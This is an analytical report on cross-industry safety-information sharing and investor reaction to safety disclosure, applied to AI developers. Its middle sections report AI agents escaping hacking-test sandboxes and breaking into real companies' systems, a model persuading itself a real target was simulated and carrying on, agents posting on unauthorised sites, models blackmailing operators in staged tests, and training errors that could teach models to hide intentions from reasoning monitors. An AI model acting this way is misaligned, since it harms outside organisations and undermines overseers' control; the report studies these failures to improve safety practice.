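On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

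The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started collecting confidential reports the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which could not punish them, took over the job. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew still send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details, warns the authorities about urgent hazards, and puts many reports in a public database.

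The FAA will normally not fine someone or suspend their licence if they break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In terms of the five conditions, the scheme lowers exposure so much that reporting can be in a pilot's own interest. It also avoids much of the public-good problem, because the person who made the mistake writes the report and the airline pays almost nothing.

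NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will report their own errors under the right conditions. It is much harder to estimate how many crashes this reporting has prevented. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and aircraft and training improved in many other ways.

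### Peer review among nuclear operators

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody properly passed on the lesson. In March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and about half the core melted.

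The US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. It circulates lessons from incidents and sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO scores every plant but does not publish the scores. Chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer has used the scores in setting premiums.

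The results look good. A typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Again, shared lessons may not explain the whole drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after the accident and companies trained their operators better.

Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry that most researchers consider less successful. One explanation they mention is that INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

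At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, private criticism from peers worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leadership a scathing letter, and top executives left.

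Nuclear companies also had unusually strong reasons to help each other. Another serious accident could have closed every reactor in the country, so each company depended on even the least competent one to run its reactors safely. Most were local monopolies at the time, so they lost almost no business by helping a power company in another state.

### Cyber-security sharing centres

Cyber-security is closer to the AI case because many of the companies do compete. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which collect reports of attacks and pass warnings to their members. In January 2001, nineteen leading technology companies announced one for their industry. These centres are mostly closed to outsiders, although some warnings later become public.

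Members join to get early warnings, but they get them even if they never report anything themselves. Gordon and colleagues complained in 2003 that joining and reporting were both voluntary and that nothing encouraged members to report fully. In 2015, Congress tried to reduce the risks of sharing by passing a law that protected companies from some lawsuits.

The government also ran a free service for exchanging technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses of hostile computers. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the volume shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Legal protection and free software make sharing less risky and easier, but they don't give anyone much reason to do it.

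### Do companies learn from other people's failures?

A reporting scheme is useful only if companies change what they do after reading each other's reports. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. A year later, organisations had kept 89% of what they learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

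These figures are about an organisation's own launches. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), a post on a software blog, quotes Madsen and Desai as finding no significant learning from either an organisation's own successes or those of others. If AI companies learn the same way, they will learn more from a rival's incident report than from its account of safeguards that worked.

But the statistics behind the rocket study may be unsound. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists it among several studies that predict each outcome from the number of earlier successes and failures. The paper ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 events, giving every event the same 1% chance of failure so that no learning was possible. The method still found a significant effect in nearly every simulation.

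The problem comes from how the data are arranged. Every run of successes between failures, except perhaps the last, ends in a failure, so failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate within a run. The calculation offsets this by crediting earlier failures with making later ones less likely, even in random data. Using a better method, the critique found no direct evidence that liver transplant teams learned from failed operations, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another slightly more likely. The critique did not reanalyse the rocket launches, so the rocket makers may still have learned from their failures, but the 89% figure deserves little weight.

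The evidence on drug companies is stronger and deals directly with rivals. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects, each testing a drug against a particular disease. The projects entered the second phase of human trials between 1997 and 2014. This phase is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects whose competitors had just failed with similar projects whose competitors had not.

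On average, companies abandoned about 1.2% of their drug projects each quarter. That rate more than doubled when a competitor's drug failed that worked in the same way against the same disease, and it rose by 18% when the failed drug worked in the same way but treated a different disease. The failure of a drug that treated the same disease in a different way had no effect on average, even though it left one fewer competitor.

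In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug, citing its competitor's failure as part of the reason, and Bristol-Myers closed three more. Krieger estimates that learning from competitors' failures saved companies more than $2 billion that they would have spent on trials they abandoned. He found no rise in abandoned projects just before the bad news, so the companies were probably reacting to it rather than all discovering the same problem at once.

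Drug companies disclose their failures because various rules require them to register trials publicly and because they usually have to tell investors when an important project ends, though these announcements often leave out the scientific details. Rival drug companies also have a strong motive to pay attention, because abandoning a hopeless drug saves them money. By contrast, an AI developer that reads about a rival's dangerous failure may have to spend money to fix its own model, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

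Krieger's results also suggest a problem for AI. Companies learned most from rivals doing almost exactly the same work, but a company has the most reason not to help those rivals.

Companies can also learn the wrong lessons when failures go unpublished. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that people mostly see the organisations that survived. Suppose 100 companies try a risky strategy, 10 become famous and 90 disappear. Someone who studies only the famous ones will conclude that the strategy works. Developers could make the same mistake about a safeguard if they read only about the models on which it worked.

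### Does AI have the conditions that made sharing work?

Similar equipment is the condition AI meets best. Frontier developers build much the same kind of neural network, train it on overlapping text and face many of the same attackers. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, just as a confusing instruction at Dulles could mislead any airline's crew.

Shared reputation gives AI developers less reason to help each other than it gave American nuclear companies, which did not compete for customers. A catastrophe involving one developer's model could bring strict regulation for all of them, so each has some reason to help the others. But developers also compete to look safer than their rivals, and a small scandal at one may send customers to another. Which of these matters more probably depends on how bad the accident is. Developers have more reason to share lessons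 about failures that could ruin the whole industry than about everyday faults that might lose a sale.

AI also lacks a regulator as strong as the NRC. The laws in California and the European Union require some reports and allow penalties, but neither requires a licence for each frontier model or puts permanent inspectors inside the companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. A peer-review institute for AI could copy INPO's visits and private scores quite easily. It would have more trouble with a developer that ignored the scores, because nobody could shut that developer down as quickly as the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

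Aviation's approach would be easier to copy, because it needs only a trusted body to collect reports and a regulator willing to waive minor penalties. It could also start with individual engineers, who may be more willing than their employers to admit mistakes. Removing identifying details would be harder. A pilot can describe a near miss without revealing anything valuable about the airline, but an engineer explaining why a model misbehaved may have to describe how the company trained it. Even with those details removed, readers might guess which company a report came from, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

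## What have AI developers learned from one another's disclosures?

Developers often change their tests and safeguards but rarely say why. Influence is documented only when a company says it acted because of a rival's disclosure, since a company that merely acted afterwards may have been reacting to the same law, supplier or news story as its rival. Few cases meet this standard, and the best one is from July 2026.

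### The search that followed OpenAI's disclosure

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about some of the company's own agents three days later, and that staff connected them to the break-in on July 20. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. In a preliminary account on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to help defenders understand what had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives pressed for more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident.

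Anthropic acted on even this limited account. On July 23 it began searching the records of its own hacking tests for cases where models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. It found some worrying records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic said it began the search in response to OpenAI's incident and commended OpenAI for publishing its account.

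Anthropic might otherwise have taken much longer to find out that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the company running the tests had noticed anything. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic had different causes. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, while Claude used a connection that someone left open by mistake. The drug companies Krieger studied learned most from competitors doing almost exactly the same work, but Anthropic needed only a reason to check its records. So an early notice can help other developers before anyone knows the full cause.

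Anthropic said it would monitor test records more continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also urged other developers to search their own records. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's own wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four tests in which models had reached the open internet.

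OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Other developers could copy these rules quite easily, but there is no evidence yet that any have done so because of OpenAI's report.

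OpenAI had trouble learning even from its own staff. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent posting on an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant these findings were, and the hacking tests resumed.

Hugging Face also had a lesson for companies that sell AI models, because safeguards on commercial models had stopped it from using them to analyse the attack. It used a model with public weights instead. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, according to a newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cyber-defenders, but did not say that this was a response to the complaint about safeguards, so the complaint may not have been the reason.

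### One faulty test, four companies

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, including OpenAI. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27. Irregular disabled the faulty test and checked its logs, and on July 29 it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website. OpenAI's disclosure thus seems to have led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery eight days later of another incident involving OpenAI's models.

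Irregular says that it told every affected developer in late July. The public found out over the next seven weeks.

| Company | How it learned about its own incident | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure | July 30, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | August 4, from OpenAI |
| Meta | From Irregular | August 5 or 6, around the time of a press report |
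| Google | From Irregular | September 18, after a newspaper asked |

Of these four, only Anthropic is known to have searched its records because of another developer's public disclosure.

Meta's motive for going public is less clear. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the news site The Information broke the story on Thursday, August 6, and that Meta then confirmed it. But *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) dates Meta's statement to Wednesday and already mentions The Information's report. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls its first statement "very brief and vague".

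Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It had known since late July but argued that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties have agreed to let outsiders look for flaws.

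Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had nevertheless contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Google therefore got the fix without making a public statement. A shared supplier can spread a lesson faster than a published report can, but only to its own customers.

Google's silence did little to delay repairs at other developers, since Irregular had already fixed its test, but it made the problem harder to understand. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents look mostly like a failure to manage one supplier. Months of separate reports had made them look like independent breakouts by different companies' models. An engineer who believed this might retrain a model when the test environment needed fixing.

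The models' behaviour still matters, because they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the open internet but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal Anthropic model stopped, and Google says that Gemini did too. Because several developers' models faced the same test, comparing their full records could help show what makes a model stop. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, and warned that its three cases were not a controlled experiment.

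Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* recommends that companies agree in advance on how to share records like these. It also recommends checking the names of fictional companies before each test, because one had matched a real web address. Irregular said it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented publicly, so Irregular either overlooked Google or did not count it as relevant.

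Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post. The post gave no dates or total number of incidents and did not name the people responsible for the repairs, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had done better in August, when it named the models involved in incidents during its own tests, counted the incidents and gave the times it detected them.

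The institute's own security monitoring had detected unusual data transfers on July 28, so its incidents are not an example of learning from a rival. On August 3, the institute told OpenAI about 19 unauthorised actions, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by another developer's. The next day, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how outside testers handle internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. It also planned to convene other developers, testers and national institutes to discuss shared practices.

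Outside researchers exposed another OpenAI incident on September 4, when they reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour. It published the rules on September 16, along with six previously undisclosed examples. Other developers can learn from those examples, but the outside researchers deserve part of the credit for their publication.

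Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. If he is right, developers depend mostly on each other's voluntary disclosures, suppliers and reporters for news of such failures.

### What does the industry's own exchange add?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google already belonged to a group that was supposed to pass on warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

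- vulnerabilities, such as a way round a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The agreement focuses on risks to national security and public safety, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model that breaks into real companies during a test seems to be covered. But neither Anthropic's July 30 post nor OpenAI's August 4 post mentions the Forum, and the only warnings they describe came through testers. The members may also have exchanged warnings privately.

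Outsiders can verify which companies signed and what kinds of information they agreed to share, but not how many warnings the members exchange, how quickly, or whether anyone acts on them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a detailed description of an unfixed flaw. Members also have more reason to contribute if outsiders cannot read their reports, as the earlier model of closed exchanges suggests. But secrecy also keeps the lessons from developers that have not signed, such as xAI at the time of the announcement.

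Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers. These rivals had a commercial reason to cooperate, because copying threatens their revenue. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether they would share an embarrassing failure in their own safety work.

### Did one admission about training lead to another?

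Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Rewarding or penalising a model for this reasoning may teach it to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. Developers therefore usually try to withhold the reasoning from the programs that grade models during training.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let grading programs see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, though not for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

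OpenAI investigated the effects of accidentally grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the investigation had removed about 80% of the extra worry the mistake would otherwise have caused about using the models. Other developers can learn from this that the mistake is easy to make and how to test whether it did damage.

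There is no public evidence that Anthropic's admission of a mistake led OpenAI to look for its own, or that Google, Meta or xAI then checked their training. OpenAI may have investigated after hearing about Anthropic's error, or its engineers may have found their own error independently. OpenAI could have resolved this question by explaining what prompted its search.

Developers had more pressing reasons to check for break-ins in July, because real companies might need warning, lawyers would want to know, and reporters were asking questions. A training mistake that makes a model slightly better at hiding its intentions has no obvious victim. Peer learning may therefore work worst for the less noticeable failures that developers would most like to catch early.

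### Borrowing methods and testing a rival's models

Developers can also adapt a safeguard that works. In December 2022, Anthropic researchers published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. A year later, Google said in its technical report on Gemini that this method had loosely inspired part of its safety training, with variants of Google's own content policies as the principles.

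It is also a favourable case, because Anthropic had published a research paper with enough detail for others to try the method. A system card usually reports only that a safeguard exists and how well it performed. Companies may also be more willing to publish a method, which can win their researchers prestige, than a failure that could embarrass them.

OpenAI has since made it easier for rivals to run one of its safety tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure how well a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour, along with code for calculating the results. There is no evidence yet that a competitor has adopted the released tests.

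In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards outside the models relaxed, and both published the results on August 27.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the people running them in staged situations that gave them a strong reason to.

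OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with those instructions, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. On questions designed to catch models inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused less often and made more mistakes. A developer could learn from this that refusing makes a model look accurate but also makes it less useful.

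The exercise gave each company information it could use, but it is less clear what either did with it. OpenAI noted that GPT-5, released earlier that month, produced less flattery and fewer invented facts and was more resistant to misuse. It did not attribute these improvements to Anthropic's findings, and the timing alone does not show that the findings led to them. To show influence, a company would have to name a weakness that its rival found, the change it made in response, and the result when someone repeated the test.

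Anthropic and OpenAI remained commercial rivals. On July 29, 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

### How the first safety framework spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. All three have much the same design, built around thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind wrote that the wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", the British government's name for this approach, had informed its framework. This is evidence that a shared idea influenced Google DeepMind, but it does not show how much came from Anthropic.

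METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's safety policy and advised the company. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to explain their safety policies, including how they would deal with growing capabilities. OpenAI had announced in October that it was writing its own policy. Anthropic may have encouraged OpenAI to do so, but the public evidence shows only that Anthropic published first.

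Much of what happened next was due to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft. California has since required the largest developers to publish a framework. Later authors could copy from the early frameworks, but the deadline was probably a bigger reason they wrote their own.

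Companies can copy exceptions to each other's safety commitments as well as the commitments themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required protections if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed a similar adjustment if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not say it took the idea from Anthropic, and both companies had competitive reasons to want an exception.

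## Does safety disclosure change where investors put their money?

If an accident would cost investors money, information about a developer's safety practices should affect its share price, borrowing costs and insurance premiums. Safer companies could then raise money more cheaply, and managers who own shares would gain by reducing risk.

Investors in other industries have reacted to published safety and pollution records. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its share price does not yet show whether AI investors do the same.

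### How a disclosed risk changes the cost of money

Suppose a bank can earn 4% on a perfectly safe loan and is considering a one-year loan to an AI developer. It thinks there is a 2% chance that an accident will bankrupt the developer, in which case the bank would recover 40% of what it lent. To earn 4% on average, it must charge about 5.31%. If the bank concludes from published test results that the chance is only 1%, it can charge about 4.65%. On a $10 billion loan, the developer saves about $66 million.

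Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a poor safety record had lowered the share price by 5%, the company would have received about $4 billion less. The prospect of losing that much gives a company a strong incentive to look safe just before a sale.

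The incentive is weaker for a company that already has plenty of cash. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held more than $131 billion, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares. But he also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will probably need investors again.

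Large investors may not need public documents. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how due diligence, the checks investors make before buying, can cover a company's models and security as well as its accounts. Alongside the IPO, Anthropic raised $26 billion by selling shares privately, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Someone investing billions can ask for a private briefing. Ordinary shareholders can't, so publication matters more to them, but they also have the least influence over the company.

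### What if investors know too little?

Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

The risk-adjusted value (RAV) is what the investment is worth to someone who dislikes uncertainty. E(X) is the expected profit, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The standard deviation, σ(X), measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes the spread.

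Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion this year if nothing went wrong. The careless one has a 2% chance of an accident that costs it $10 billion, so its expected profit is $9.8 billion, with a standard deviation of $1.4 billion. The careful one has a 0.5% chance of the same accident, so its expected profit is $9.95 billion, with a standard deviation of about $0.7 billion. An investor with a λ of 0.5 subtracts half the standard deviation from the expected profit, and so values the careless developer at $9.1 billion and the careful one at about $9.6 billion. Because the investor dislikes risk, this gap of about $0.5 billion is more than three times the $0.15 billion difference in expected profit.

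Tomei and colleagues then argue that poor information distorts λ, and that it can do so in either direction. They write

λ = λ₀e^(sI)

where I is the information asymmetry, λ₀ is the investor's λ when there is none, and s determines how the investor reacts to ignorance. If s is positive, missing information makes the investor too cautious. If s is negative, it makes the investor too bold, which Tomei and colleagues think can happen when a technology is fashionable.

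If λ₀ is 0.5 and I is 2, setting s to 0.5 raises λ to about 1.36, and the investor values the careless developer at only $7.9 billion. Setting s to −0.5 lowers λ to about 0.18 and raises the valuation to $9.5 billion. The numbers and the formula are only illustrative. Nobody has fitted the formula to data on AI investments, and it does not predict which way investors will err.

The overcautious investor values the careful developer at $9.0 billion, $1.1 billion more than the careless one. If both developers disclose everything and λ returns to 0.5, the gap shrinks to $0.5 billion, so, oddly, the careless developer gains more from transparency than the careful one.

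This happens because the formula represents ignorance as a change in the investor's willingness to take risks, and assumes the investor already knows how risky each company is. But investors mostly lack the facts that determine E(X) and σ(X). If they can't tell the two developers apart, they value both the same until disclosure reveals the difference. Transparency therefore directs money to safer companies only if it helps investors distinguish between them and careless ones, since general reassurance about AI would bring more money to both.

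### The harm that share prices leave out

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $10 billion and cost other people $200 billion. The risk lowers the developer's expected profit by $0.2 billion a year. The expected cost to other people is $4 billion a year, none of which affects the developer's profit. Even perfectly informed investors would therefore factor less than a twentieth of the total expected cost into the company's value.

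If investors want a 10% return, an expected loss of $0.2 billion a year reduces the company's value by about $2 billion. That is around 0.13% of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold its shares, a difference too small to notice on an ordinary trading day. Shareholders who care only about average returns would pay up to $0.2 billion a year to remove the danger, although removing it is worth $4.2 billion a year to everyone combined.

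Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. Courts and regulators can include it by making the developer pay for that harm. If the developer had to pay for a tenth of it, the accident would cost the developer $30 billion and its expected loss would triple.

Tomei and colleagues use the oil company BP as an example of investors improving safety. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP paid $65 billion for remediation and legal settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. They credit investor pressure with better safety rules and a move towards renewable energy. But this pressure came after the spill, and a company can build wind farms without making its drilling safer. The case is better evidence for liability than for disclosure, because BP's shareholders would have lost much less if the law had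 not made BP pay for the damage.

BP was also able to pay, but a worse accident could bankrupt an AI developer. If the accident in the example did $5 trillion of harm, the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion would bear less than a third of it, even if a court took everything the company had.

Investors have no financial reason to react to the risk that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would "perform identically" in that case. The same is true of every other investment, so an investor who sold Anthropic shares to buy government bonds would be no better off.

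This weakens an argument by the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who, according to Hürriyet Daily News, said investors would demand a substantial discount if AI companies' safety warnings were true. Investors should demand a discount for the risk of a disaster that would ruin Anthropic but that they would survive, but a selfish investor has no reason to demand one for the risk of extinction.

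### Can investors avoid the risk?

Marta Khomyn, a finance lecturer at Adelaide University, argues that disclosure works when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and that neither is possible with AI. Many people save for retirement through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, regardless of what the fund managers think of it. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that by the end of the year such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

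A fund that owns shares in every listed company has more reason to care about accidents than an investor who owns only the developer's shares. Suppose the fund owns 1% of each company, including the developer, and $80 billion of the $200 billion of outside harm falls on the other listed companies. An accident would cost the fund $0.1 billion through the developer and $0.8 billion through the others. The fund should therefore want the developer to spend up to nine times as much on prevention as the other investor would.

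An index fund can't sell a company's shares in protest, so it has to persuade the managers or outvote them. At Anthropic, it can't outvote the founders, who collectively control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Mowshowitz. That share also protects the founders from shareholders who want to cut spending on safety. Investors can still influence Anthropic through the price they pay for its shares, but on most questions the founders' views will matter more.

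Khomyn goes further and says that without government safety standards, investment in safety will lose companies money. That is too sweeping, because a safeguard can pay for itself by preventing an outage or a lawsuit, or by winning a contract with a hospital. Her argument fits catastrophic risks better, because a developer bears only a small part of the harm.

### Mine safety and toxic chemicals

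Two studies from other industries show that investors can respond to information about harm. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) studied a US law that required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator already published these records online, so the law mainly put existing information where investors would see it.

One study compared mines whose owners were legally required to report safety information with mines whose owners were not. After the law took effect, safety citations and injuries fell at the mines it covered. Output per worker also fell, probably because of the safety improvements. Share prices and mutual fund holdings changed in response to the safety information, which suggests that investors had become more aware of it.

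The study is encouraging because the law required no new tests or inspections. AI developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards that few shareholders read, and putting the main results in financial reports might have a similar effect. But government inspectors visit every mine and record violations under the same rules, so an investor can compare two mines' citations much more easily than two developers' descriptions of their tests.

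Hamilton (1995) studied the first publication of the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government list of the toxic chemicals that factories had released. He compared each company's share price when the figures came out in 1989 with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. On average, shares in the companies on the list lost value relative to that prediction.

Most of the harm from toxic releases falls on people who don't own the company, but investors may still react to this externality. Even if they don't care about the factory's neighbours, high reported releases can signal future fines, clean-up bills or stricter rules. The same could happen in AI if investors expect a dangerous developer to face lawsuits or lose permission to release its models. However, Hamilton's result does not show that the fall in share prices made any company pollute less.

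Many investors say they consider such information. Tomei and colleagues report that 1,395 investors, who together manage $59 trillion, have endorsed United Nations principles that commit them to do so. Signing requires very little of investors, and the mining study is better evidence because it looked at what funds held.

### What did Anthropic tell its future shareholders?

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the regulator. Reuters reviewed a draft in September, and Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26. Both versions gave much more space to risk than the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June.

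| | Pages of risk factors | Total pages counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | about 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, public filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX | about 38 | 277 | 14% |

The figures for the draft and for SpaceX come from the Reuters story, which The Business Times ran under the headline *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*. They cover only the main body of each document. The page count for the public version comes from CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Page counts are a poor measure of danger or honesty. An investor who relied on them would conclude that Anthropic was much riskier than SpaceX, when it may only have been more willing to discuss its risks.

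In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, but that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Investors would need numbers to judge whether that belief is reasonable, and the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research. Anthropic had said separately that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work.

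Many of the warnings in the public version are unusually blunt. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that as models get better at hiding their aims, its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect the problem.

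Anthropic also warned that more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An investor could reasonably take this as a reason to want less testing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports another warning from the company, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and Anthropic's business. This gives Anthropic's shareholders some reason to want other developers to be careful too.

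In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, criticizes Anthropic's prospectus for describing harms mainly as possible costs to the company. Anthropic devoted 69,800 of about 240,000 words to risk, but he found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He would like Anthropic to publish a separate statement about risks to the public.

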